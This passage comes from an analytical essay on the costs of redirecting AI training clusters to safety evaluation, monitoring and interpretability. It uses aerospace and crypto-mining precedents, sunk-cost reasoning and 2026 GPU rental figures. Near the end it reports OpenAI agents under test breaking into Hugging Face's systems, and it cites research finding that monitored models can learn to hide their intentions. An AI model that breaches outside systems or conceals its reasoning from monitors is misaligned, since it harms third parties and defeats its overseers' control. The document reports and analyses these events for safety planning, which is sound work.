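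This risk is greater when the work is urgent. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers generally didn't, because a book can be printed later and anywhere in the country. A long-term study of how models represent facts can similarly be delayed or run elsewhere. Testing a new model in the week before its release is more like printing a newspaper, so an institute that does it has a stronger reason to control the accelerators it uses.

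### Equipment from closed aerospace plants

Few studies have measured what happens to equipment when an industry no longer needs it. Ramey and Shapiro followed the machines from three large aerospace plants in southern California that closed or wound down in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. US military purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their 1977 level by 1995. The plants closed because demand fell, so poor quality is a less likely explanation for the machines' low resale prices.

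In the sales data, about 1,200 buyers paid a total of $18.7 million for more than 20,000 lots, from milling machines to cafeteria chairs. Ramey and Shapiro identified each buyer's industry where they could. For 129 lots from one plant, worth $7.1 million, they also had the original price and date of purchase. They converted the original prices to current dollars and subtracted an estimate of normal depreciation. This replacement cost is roughly what equipment of the same age and type should have been worth to a firm that needed it.

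On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. The most general-purpose equipment lost the least value. Forklifts sold at a discount of 42 percent, ordinary machine tools at 63 percent, and profilers, which are huge machines that cut sections of wing and fuselage, at 84 percent. A separate estimate put the discount at 96 percent for two very large structures that had to be dismantled and reassembled.

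Other aerospace firms paid about 40 percent more than outsiders for comparable equipment. For machine tools, the estimates imply about 28 cents on the dollar from an outsider and 40 cents from an aerospace firm. Some of this premium may reflect the method of sale, because the plant's owner spent four months negotiating private sales, mostly with aerospace firms, and then auctioned the rest in about a week. After allowing for this, Ramey and Shapiro put the aerospace premium at 29 percent. They regard their figures as a lower bound on what the specialised features were worth to aerospace firms, since the whole industry was short of work.

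Still, three-quarters of the equipment by value went to buyers outside aerospace or to dealers, who may have sold some of it back into the industry. A 270-mile-an-hour wind tunnel went to a company that rented it to architects and bicycle helmet designers. They could still use the tunnel, but they didn't need its highest speeds, so its most expensive feature had become worthless.

Selling in a hurry also reduced the share of sales that went to other aerospace firms. The plant that held private sales belonged to a company with plenty of cash, and 32 percent of its sales went to other aerospace firms. A second plant had similar equipment, but its heavily indebted owner went straight to auction, and only 4.6 percent of sales went to aerospace buyers. An owner who has to find a new use for a cluster within weeks may similarly have to accept a poor match, so a shorter switching time, *t*, could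 mean a lower *r*.

The machines also spent a long time underused before their owners sold them. At the plant with the best records, output and employment fell by about 75 percent over four years before the owner decided to close it, and sales began about 13 months after that decision. During an earlier slump, one of the plants ran at very low output for almost a decade without selling its equipment. Ramey and Shapiro think keeping the equipment may have been sensible, because an owner who sells cheaply has to pay full price again if demand returns. An AI company that expects to resume training has a similar reason to keep racks it isn't using.

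Accelerators should keep more of their value than profilers, because evaluation and training use many of the same features. Aircraft may be a closer comparison. Todd Pulvino ran a similar calculation for Ramey and Shapiro on 391 used aircraft and found a discount of only about 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The buyers wanted the aircraft for flying, and the industry was growing. If a single AI company gave up a cluster while others were still short of chips, it could probably sell at a similarly small discount. If every company stopped frontier training at once, they would all be selling similar hardware, as the aerospace firms were, and the discount would probably be larger. An owner who keeps the machines and changes only the workload avoids the resale discount.

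Workers' skills transferred to other jobs more easily than machines transferred to other uses. A study by the research organisation RAND followed aerospace workers in California over the same period. Ramey and Shapiro report that those who left their firms but worked continuously in the state lost 4 to 5 percent of their earnings on average, though a quarter of them lost 15 percent or more. RAND couldn't follow workers who left California. Even so, engineers who run training clusters may be easier to move to safety work than some of the equipment.

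### Mining hardware

Cryptocurrency mining is a more recent test, with hardware closer to that of AI. A Bitcoin mining chip repeatedly calculates a single function, SHA-256, in search of a result that earns its owner new coins. It can't multiply matrices in any useful way, so its *r* for AI work is zero. But it can easily change owners. A miner with expensive electricity can sell the chip to one with cheap electricity, and it will work just as well.

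Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, was different because people could mine it profitably on ordinary GPUs. Each attempt required the GPU to read data from a large table in memory, so mining speed depended mostly on memory bandwidth, as the speed of text generation does. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining, and the owners of a very large number of GPUs had to find something else to do with them.

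Miners didn't have to register their machines, so any figure for the share that suited AI work is an estimate, and the share depends heavily on the kind of work. Many of the GPUs were gaming cards with about 8 gigabytes of memory. The 8-billion-weight model in the earlier examples takes up 16 gigabytes, so it wouldn't fit on one of these cards. Compressing it to half a byte per weight would shrink it to 4 gigabytes, and the card could then run it for simple jobs such as screening text. Cards with 24 gigabytes could hold the uncompressed model, but they were expensive and miners had less reason to buy them.

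Joining the cards to run a larger model would have worked badly. Cards exchange very little data when mining, so miners often connected each one to its host computer through a single narrow link that carried about 1 gigabyte a second or less. Accelerators in a modern AI server exchange data hundreds of times faster. Most of the freed GPUs could therefore run small models separately, but very few were suitable for evaluating a frontier model, and even a large number of them could not replace a training cluster.

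CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, started out mining Ethereum. It already rented GPUs to other users before mining ended, but it later grew mainly by buying new data-centre GPUs. Its experience of running large numbers of GPUs was probably more useful than the mining cards.

Mining sites have kept their value better than mining chips. In June 2024, the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to host about 200 megawatts of CoreWeave's equipment under 12-year contracts. Core Scientific planned to move its mining machines to its other sites, and CoreWeave was to pay for the conversion. The sites needed new cooling and electrical equipment because miners build cheaply and can tolerate interruptions. CoreWeave mainly wanted the sites' large electricity supply, which wasn't specific to Bitcoin and was already connected, since a new connection can take years.

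### The layers of a training cluster

Each of a cluster's eight layers can limit the cluster to a particular use, user, site or time. The ratings below are rough judgements for a GPU cluster built for pretraining and redirected to evaluation.

| Layer | Use | User | Site | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | Weak | Weak | Weak | Medium |
| Memory | Medium | Weak | Weak | Medium |
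| Interconnect | Strong between racks, weak inside them | Weak | Medium | Weak |
| Cooling | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Building | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Power connection | Weak | Medium | Strong | Strong |
| Software | Medium | Strong | Weak | Medium |
| Contracts | Medium | Strong | Medium | Strong |

GPUs and their memory are the easiest layers to move to another use. Memory is slightly harder to reuse than the GPUs because its capacity limits which models fit, and newer models may need more. The network between racks is the physical layer most closely tied to pretraining. A new owner could reuse its switches elsewhere, but the layout and cable lengths are specific to one building.

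Cooling and power systems hardly depend on the workload, since a watt of heat from an evaluation needs the same cooling as a watt from training. They are tied to the site, though, and limit what equipment it can hold. A hall built for air-cooled servers can't take racks that need liquid cooling without modification. A building without backup power, like Microsoft's in Atlanta, suits safety tests better than a monitoring service that must run without interruption. A power connection that is available today is also worth more than an equal one that will arrive in several years.

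Software is easy to copy but often hard to use outside the company that wrote it. A training framework is built for one company's chips, models and file systems, and that company's staff hold much of the knowledge needed to run it. Evaluation needs simpler software than pretraining, so a new user may not need the framework. Contracts tie a cluster to named users for fixed periods.

A lease can make a chip almost impossible to redirect even when the technical change is easy. Suppose an AI company owns two identical H100s. It uses the first itself and can switch it from training to evaluation by changing the software, perhaps within an hour. It has leased the second to another company for three years. The second chip could run the same evaluation, but the owner can't use it unless the tenant agrees, probably in return for payment. Even if the tenant is willing, the two companies have to change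 the contract if it allows only commercial services.

A university can use accelerators without moving them. A researcher in Edinburgh can send test questions to a chip in Wisconsin and get the answers back within seconds. But if the AI company won't let a model's weights leave its own data centre, a researcher studying that model needs time on the accelerators in that building, even if identical GPUs are idle in Edinburgh.

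## What redirecting costs once the money is spent

By the time anyone proposes redirecting a training cluster, its owner has usually paid for most of it. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion, not counting the building and the network. That past spending doesn't show that the company can't afford to stop training, or that lending the chips to safety researchers would now cost next to nothing.

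### Why the purchase price drops out

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later choice can recover. Economists hold that it should have no influence on later choices, and the reason is a subtraction. Suppose an owner paid *P* for a cluster and can use it for training or for evaluation:

result of training = training income − training running cost − *P*

result of evaluation = evaluation income − evaluation running cost − *P*

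Redirecting costs the owner the difference between the two results. *P* appears in both lines, so it cancels, however large it was. If the safety work earns nothing, the owner bears its running cost plus an opportunity cost, which is what the best alternative would have earned minus its own running cost.

Only the unrecoverable part of the price is sunk. If the owner could still sell the $3 billion of chips for $2 billion, $1 billion is sunk, but the owner still has the option of selling.

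### 100,000 GPUs for 90 days

Running 100,000 GPUs for 90 days provides 216 million GPU-hours. Tenants would pay $540 million for that time, assuming a rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Electricity would cost about $21 million if each GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the site's equipment, and power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Renting the chips out for 90 days would leave the owner with $519 million after paying for electricity. Lending them to safety researchers for free would instead lose the owner $21 million, so redirecting them costs $540 million compared with renting them out. If the owner would otherwise have switched the chips off, redirecting them costs only $21 million.

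The electricity figure is reasonable. Colossus 1 has just over 300 megawatts for 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts each, and even at 2 kilowatts each the bill would be only $30 million. Staff and repairs would cost extra. The rent figure is out of date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the price of completed H100 rentals in mid-October, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices for four chips in late November.

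| Chip | Rent per GPU-hour | Rent given up on 100,000 GPUs in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, October | $2.74 | $592 million |
| H100, November | $2.95 | $637 million |
| H200, November | $6.88 | $1.49 billion |
| B200, November | $9.52 | $2.06 billion |
| B300, November | $10.85 | $2.34 billion |

These prices are only a rough guide to a deal of this size, because few tenants could rent 100,000 GPUs at once and price measures differ. In October, the median advertised rental price of an H100 was $3.53, 29 percent above the price in completed rentals.

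Scarcity can change the cost of redirecting a cluster within weeks. A B200 rented for $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 six weeks later, according to Tunguz, who used an index from the data company Ornn. Redirecting 100,000 B200s for 90 days would have cost about $500 million at the earlier price and $1.07 billion at the later one. At November's price, the cost would have nearly doubled again.

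Older chips are cheaper to give up, and they can also produce more per dollar of forgone rent. An H200 reads its memory about 43 percent faster than an H100 but rents for more than twice as much, so the H100 would be better value for a safety team generating text offline with a model that fits in its memory.

Idle chips are cheap to redirect only if nobody would pay to use them. In April 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so an owner with a whole spare cluster could have rented it out. Gaps of a day or two between training jobs are harder to rent out, so they come closer to the $21 million case.

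Market rent may also understate the loss to an AI company that needs the chips for its own customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in revenue (Infobae, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*, 2026). At that ratio, $540 million of compute supports about $1.1 billion of revenue. This average may overstate the loss, because a company short of chips would presumably cut its least profitable uses first. It could also rent replacements. Anthropic already buys short-term compute at a higher price when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, including $5.0 billion of it in one quarter (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

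If all frontier developers stopped training at the same time, chip rents would probably fall, along with resale prices. Giving chips to safety work would then cost less. At $1 an hour, the 216 million GPU-hours would cost $216 million. How far rents fell would depend on how much extra computing customers wanted to buy for inference.

### The price of the Colossus 1 lease

SpaceX published the terms of its lease to Anthropic while preparing to sell shares. Under the terms in the May filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", so the price covers more than Colossus 1. The total over three years is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

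*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of the two companies' filings, reports that SpaceX's June prospectus put the number of GPUs at about 325,000. With that many GPUs and 730 hours in an average month, Anthropic was to pay about $5.27 per GPU-hour. Dividing the fee by Colossus 1's 220,000 GPUs instead gives $7.78, which is too high.

SpaceX charges Google more. Robonomics's *SpaceX* quotes a June 2026 agreement under which Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, or roughly $11.46 per GPU-hour. The quoted terms don't specify the type of GPU, and newer chips would explain much of the difference.

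Before these terms were public, Mirae Asset Securities estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Tom's Hardware reports that Mirae's analysts used estimated hourly rates for each type of GPU. Dividing their total by the cluster's 1.93 billion GPU-hours a year gives $2.59 to $3.11 per GPU-hour, but this is not an independent check on those rates because the total was calculated from them.

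The contract doesn't resolve this either, because SpaceX hasn't said how the fee is split between the two sites. About 105,000 of the GPUs must be at Colossus II. If Anthropic paid $4.95 an hour for each of them, the B200 price that Tunguz reported that spring, the remaining fee for Colossus 1 would be about $10.4 billion a year, well above Mirae's range. If it paid $10.33, which is closer to Google's price, the fee for Colossus 1 would be $5.5 billion a year, in the middle of the range.

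The companies have since enlarged the deal. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which it expects in December, and at most $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Either company can leave on 90 days' notice, which it can give only after initial periods end in January and March 2027. Infobae found no report of a cancellation by mid-November.

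If SpaceX took the capacity back for safety research, three months of it would cost $3.75 billion in lost fees at the June rate, or $9.3 billion at the full October rate, unless SpaceX could charge the researchers. The notice period would also take up all of a 90-day pause in frontier training. Anthropic could start safety work on the same chips much sooner because it already controls what they run.

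SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June that, if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". If so, the market rent is a fair measure of what anyone gives up by using the chips for safety work. But SpaceX had a reason to say this, since it was arguing that it didn't have to file the contracts because its business did not depend on Anthropic.

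Colossus 1's mixture of chips may have made it worth less to SpaceX itself. The company also had trouble with latency when connecting the site to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). That latency wouldn't reduce what an outside customer would pay to run inference at the site, so SpaceX's opportunity cost of redirecting it would still be high.

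### Do past purchases make redirecting cheap?

Safety researchers could arguably use the chips at almost no extra cost. Companies have already bought them, no decision about their use will bring the money back, and electricity comes to only about 4 percent of the rent in the $2.50 example.

Even after a company has paid for its chips, redirecting them costs whatever other customers would have paid to use them. The argument that redirecting is free therefore holds only for hardware with no other customer, which excludes most hardware in the 2026 market, when even old GPUs were being rented. The argument also covers only chips that a company already owns. If a company promises safety researchers a tenth of every future cluster and buys extra chips to keep that promise, the full purchase price counts as a cost, because the company could still avoid it by not buying them.

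The objections to redirecting also mix sound reasons with sunk costs, such as debt. The owner of the 100,000 GPUs might, for example, have to pay lenders $300 million every 90 days. If it rents out the chips at $2.50 per GPU-hour, it has $219 million left after electricity and debt. If it gives the chips to safety researchers, it loses $321 million. The gap is still $540 million, because the owner owes the lenders the same amount either way.

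Yet an owner with $400 million in the bank could survive only one such period. If redirecting the cluster led to a default, its future costs would include legal fees and more expensive loans, and the lenders might take the chips. Debt therefore leaves the cost of redirection unchanged until the owner runs short of cash, when it may become the main obstacle. Arguing that a company must train models because it borrowed billions to do so is the sunk-cost fallacy. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that, according to Musk, SpaceX has secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres.

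Long contracts raise a similar objection. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the capacity. Infobae, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly of this kind. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure for Anthropic's commitments from the company's October filing. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* gives about $900.9 billion, from an amended version in November.

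Take-or-pay contracts make a company less able to survive a fall in revenue, but they also make redirecting the capacity cheaper than it would be under a flexible lease. If Anthropic stops serving customers on take-or-pay capacity, it saves nothing by leaving the chips idle, so it may as well run safety tests on them. Once it can leave the SpaceX agreements, it will have to choose to keep paying for those chips if it wants them for safety work. Cape Fear Advisors also counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments that aren't firm, because they depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or because someone has the right to terminate them.

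Chips lose value quickly, but this depreciation isn't an additional cost of redirecting them. If newer chips will make an H100 obsolete in 2029, they will do so whether it spends this winter training or testing. The owner loses 90 days of income that it can't earn later, but the forgone rent already includes that loss, so adding depreciation would count it twice.

Investors' reaction to a redirection can be a cost, though their hopes alone are not. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If a long redirection lowered its share price, the company would have to give up more ownership to raise the next $10 billion. SpaceX's AI business lost $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic's original fee would more than cover a loss of that size, so SpaceX has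 a reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant. The billions investors have already put in are not a reason for or against redirecting, because investors can't get that money back from the company by insisting on more training.

### Arkes and Blumer's experiments

People often let past spending influence their decisions. In an experiment reported in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be returned. A slight majority, 33, chose the Michigan trip, which had cost more but which they expected to enjoy less.

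In another experiment, this time with real money, Arkes and Blumer arranged for 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay either the full $15 or a randomly chosen discount price of $13 or $8. Those who paid in full went to 4.1 of the first five plays on average, compared with about 3.3 for both discount groups. The groups no longer differed significantly in the second half of the season, so the effect seems to have faded over time.

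A third experiment is closer to the case of an unfinished AI model. Participants imagined running a company that had spent $10 million on an aircraft that radar can't detect. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the budget to finish the project. When Arkes and Blumer gave another group the same choice without the earlier spending, only 10 of 60 would have put $1 million into such an aircraft.

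Arkes and Blumer also found that people who had already invested in a project thought it more likely to succeed. This matters for estimates of opportunity cost because the company that has spent months on a training run usually estimates what the finished model will be worth, and its managers may sincerely overestimate. However, the participants were mostly answering questions about imaginary money, and a company's board has accountants and rivals to correct it.

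Finishing a nearly complete training run can be a sound decision rather than a case of the sunk cost fallacy. If the last tenth of the work produces a model that customers want, the owner is right to compare the value of the whole model with the cost of that last tenth. Training can resume from a saved copy, so an interruption delays the model without destroying the work. Redirecting the cluster between runs avoids even that delay.

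### How long AI chips stay useful

The longer a chip stays useful, the more income its owner can lose by redirecting it. Large technology companies spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, and Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five in January 2025. Spreading the cost of the $3 billion of accelerators over six years gives an annual expense of $500 million, while spreading it over three years gives $1 billion. The accounting period affects reported profit but not the number of tests the chips can run.

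Critics think AI companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) compares them with Bitcoin miners, who spread the cost of their machines over five years, although one estimate put the machines' economic life at 16 months because more efficient chips soon made them unprofitable. If AI chips also lasted only 16 months, a 90-day redirection would take up 18 percent of their working life, compared with 4 percent for chips that last six years.

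The analogy has a weakness. A miner's main running cost is electricity, so a more efficient machine can quickly make an old one lose money. But electricity for an H100 costs only about 10 cents an hour, around 3 percent of its November rent. Newer chips could still drive that rent down by doing the same work for less, and many analysts expected this in 2025. SemiAnalysis recalls that these analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming their chips would have a six-year life.

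Rents then rose. An H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by the following spring, according to a summary of SemiAnalysis' article by 2ooks (2026). In the autumn of 2026, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) found that rents for every chip it tracked were 9 to 143 percent above what a steady six-year decline would predict. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable. a16z used data from Ornn, in which it has a stake (a16z crypto, *Investing in Ornn*), but SemiAnalysis' separate survey also found that rents rose.

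A Chinese provider's quote gives some idea of price expectations further ahead. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, the provider asked for 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease, or 14.58 yuan (about $2) per GPU-hour. That was only 3 percent below another quote for a one-year lease. A tenant who accepted would pay nearly today's price in 2031 for a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. However, nobody had yet signed the contract, and Chinese buyers can't easily get newer Nvidia chips.

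Stephen Balaban, co-founder of the GPU cloud company Lambda, says the people who expected owners to throw chips away after five years are "completely wrong". MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes him but is more cautious. That caution seems right, because the rents of 2026 show that old chips are valuable during a shortage, and a shortage can end before the chips reach the six-year life estimated in company accounts.

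Limited power could also lead owners to replace chips that still work. At November rents, an H100 that needs 1.4 kilowatts earns about $2.11 per kilowatt-hour, while a B200 that needs 2 kilowatts would earn $4.76. An owner with no spare power might therefore replace H100s that still make money, if it could afford the new chips. Safety researchers could then get the old ones cheaply, provided they had a site with enough power to run them.

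### The value of waiting

Uncertainty about future rents gives owners a reason to avoid long commitments. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck illustrate this in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) with an imaginary factory that costs $1,600 and produces one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a firm that builds at once can expect a profit of $600 in today's money.

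A firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price goes up. It gives up the first year's sale, but it avoids owning a factory that earns $100 a year. Its expected profit is $773, so waiting is worth $173 more than building immediately. That difference is the option value of being able to decide later, with better information. It exists because the firm couldn't get its $1,600 back after a bad outcome.

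An owner that promises its chips to safety researchers for a long period gives up a similar option, the right to cancel if rents rise. Suppose an owner leases out its chips for two 90-day periods at $5 per GPU-hour, and the market rent in the second period is equally likely to be $2 or $8. Under a fixed lease, the owner gets $5 in the second period. If only the owner can cancel, it gets $8 when the market rises and keeps its $5 when the market falls, an average of $6.50. The right to cancel is therefore worth $1.50 per GPU-hour, or $324 million for 100,000 GPUs over the second period. An owner asked to give up that right would reasonably want compensation.

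If the tenant can also cancel, it will leave when rents fall to $2, and the owner's average drops back to $5. SpaceX accepted this risk when it gave Anthropic the same notice rights it has. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back".

Dixit and Pindyck apply the same reasoning to a loss-making plant that would be expensive to close and reopen. Keeping such a plant, as one of the aerospace firms did, can look like the sunk-cost fallacy to outsiders. The option to resume training is a good reason not to sell a training cluster during a pause, but a poor reason to refuse to run evaluations on it, since the owner can run them and still keep that option.

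The same logic can favour the pause. A developer that doesn't know whether its next model will be dangerous can learn more by testing the current one first, and it can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. Whether the test results are worth $540 million or $2 billion in forgone rent depends on how likely they are to change the developer's plans.

Short, renewable redirections therefore cost an owner less than long, binding ones. But they are worth less to a rival, who would want assurance that the cluster won't return to training as soon as rents rise.

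## What evaluation, monitoring and alignment research need from compute

Safety researchers who received 100,000 GPUs for 90 days would need 216 million GPU-hours of worthwhile work to use them fully. Some safety experiments need one GPU for half an hour, while others could use the whole cluster for months.

### Capability evaluations with tools

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In the most demanding ones, the model works as an agent. It writes a command, a test machine carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. These evaluations need accelerators to run the model and ordinary processors to run the test machines. Like other inference, they make little use of the fast network between racks.

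Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, and the model attempts each one 20 times, writing 500,000 tokens per attempt. If one GPU can handle 20 attempts at once at 50 tokens a second each, the 10,000 attempts occupy 500 GPUs for about 2.8 hours. That comes to 1,400 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,100 at November's H100 rent. Adding the cluster's other 99,500 GPUs would hardly shorten the test, because the model writes the tokens in each attempt one after another and has to wait for the test machine between steps.

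Testing for rare behaviour takes far more compute. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of *N*, testers need about 3 × *N* attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts would therefore take 3 million attempts and about 417,000 GPU-hours, which the whole cluster could provide in just over four hours. One that occurs once in a billion attempts would take 417 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the 90-day total. Evaluations could use almost any amount of compute, but testers who repeat the same 500 tasks millions of times learn little about situations they didn't think to test.

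Evaluations in which models use tools also need a safe place to run. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed its workloads one at a time. In mid-August, many workloads for its unreleased Astra model were still waiting to move to better isolated environments, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. More GPUs would probably not have got the waiting evaluations running sooner.

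### Monitoring running models

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more compute. These read the model's reasoning, its tool use and the rest of the session. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

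OpenAI said that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads. That base excludes the calculations that update a model's weights and any inference that OpenAI doesn't monitor, though eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treated the figure as a fifth of a whole cluster. If monitored inference took up 30 percent of a company's compute, monitoring would add 6 percent to the total. OpenAI did not disclose what share it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

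In Beam's main RL campaign, at least 80 percent of about 10,500 accelerators ran inference. Monitoring all of that inference at OpenAI's rate would have taken roughly 1,700 more accelerators.

The classifiers probably account for little of the compute. A simple one that multiplies each of 4,096 internal values by a weight performs about 8,000 operations per token, while a model with 8 billion weights performs 16 billion. The investigators have to process long transcripts, which suits training chips, and the 30-minute target leaves time to do this in batches. A redirected cluster could therefore run investigators for models elsewhere, but the classifiers have to run next to the model they monitor.

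The amount of compute that monitoring can use is limited by how much activity there is to monitor. A company that stops frontier RL frees accelerators, but it also removes one of the workloads that most needed monitoring. It could still use the freed accelerators to monitor customers' use of existing models more closely or to review old records.

Searching past records can take a lot of compute. By early August, OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU-hours investigating the Hugging Face incident, using its Codex agent and others to read more than 7 billion log entries, or about 1.5 GPU-seconds per entry. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites three experts who valued that compute at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and gives $7 million as a safe guess. At November's market rental prices, the same hours would cost $8.9 million on H100s and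 $28.6 million on B200s. The final cost could be higher, since outsiders can't know the total, as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) notes.

OpenAI may have taken the GPU-hours from its existing research budget, Forlini adds, and an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". If the work was spread evenly over three weeks, it used about 6,000 GPUs continuously. A company can evidently assign thousands of GPUs to safety work at short notice when it has an urgent question and a lot of data to search.

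Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini he wasn't sure why any frontier company wouldn't monitor its agents' logs constantly. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. Wider coverage would still have limits. Earlier OpenAI research, cited by The Next Web, found that monitoring a model's written reasoning doesn't stop all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intentions.

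### Interpretability and stored activations

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a model calculates at each layer for each token. They often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, in the hope that people can tell what each feature represents. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts the output of one part of the model from that part's input.

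Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trains transcoders on the inputs and outputs of every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available model. The model has 36 layers, and each layer's input and output both have 4,096 values, so one token produces about 590 kilobytes of activations at two bytes per value. Storing the activations for all 3.2 billion training tokens would take 1.9 petabytes. The software instead runs the model during training and keeps activations for only about 164,000 tokens in a buffer. It draws random batches from the buffer and refills it as training continues.

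*Llama Scope* (2024) compares generating activations during training with storing them on disk. Generating them allowed a single A100 to train an autoencoder for a model with 8 billion weights. Storing them would have required about 2 terabytes of disk space and a reading speed of at least 500 megabytes a second. But without storage, researchers who train several autoencoders on the same part of a model have to generate the same activations each time. *CLT-Forge* (2026) therefore stores them and compresses them to as little as 28 percent of their original size.

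A redirected cluster could do either, but a thousand jobs each reading stored activations at 500 megabytes a second would need 500 gigabytes a second from disk. Pretraining on text reads much less data, so an owner might have to add storage before the accelerators could work at full speed.

Google DeepMind has run some of the largest interpretability projects. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models. The project used over 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, so a fifth of that would take about 44,000 H100 GPU-hours at 40 percent of peak dense throughput.

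Google DeepMind (2024) also gave the figure as about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models studied. If that share held for frontier models, similar projects on them could use a lot of compute. For Beam, whose pretraining took about 3.2 million accelerator-hours, 15 percent would be 480,000 accelerator-hours. A later project, Gemma Scope 2, stored about 110 petabytes of data (Google DeepMind, 2025), nearly 14 times the combined high-bandwidth memory of 100,000 H100s.

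Most studies are much smaller. The experiments itemised in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used 900 to 1,000 H200-hours in total, plus at least 50,000 calls to a Claude model acting as a judge. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), researchers spent about 84 H100-hours training autoencoders on language models and 500 to 650 evaluating them at different stages of training. They estimate that the whole project used two to three times the itemised total, or roughly 1,200 to 2,200 H100-hours.

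### Training faults into small models and out of large ones

Some researchers train a small model to show a chosen fault, such as flattering users or pursuing a hidden goal, so they can check whether their tests find the fault and their remedies remove it. Making these models takes little compute. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, fine-tuned models with up to 4 billion weights in less than two hours per run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, allowed about 30 minutes on one H200. Both teams were trying to improve their models, but training a model to show a fault uses the same kind of calculation.

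Each run fits on one GPU, so the network between GPUs doesn't matter. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could complete 200,000 half-hour runs every hour, far more than researchers could design or interpret.

Safety training for a frontier model needs a training cluster's network and memory. Common training methods store about 16 bytes for each weight, including its gradient and running averages. A model with 1 trillion weights would need about 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s, before counting activations.

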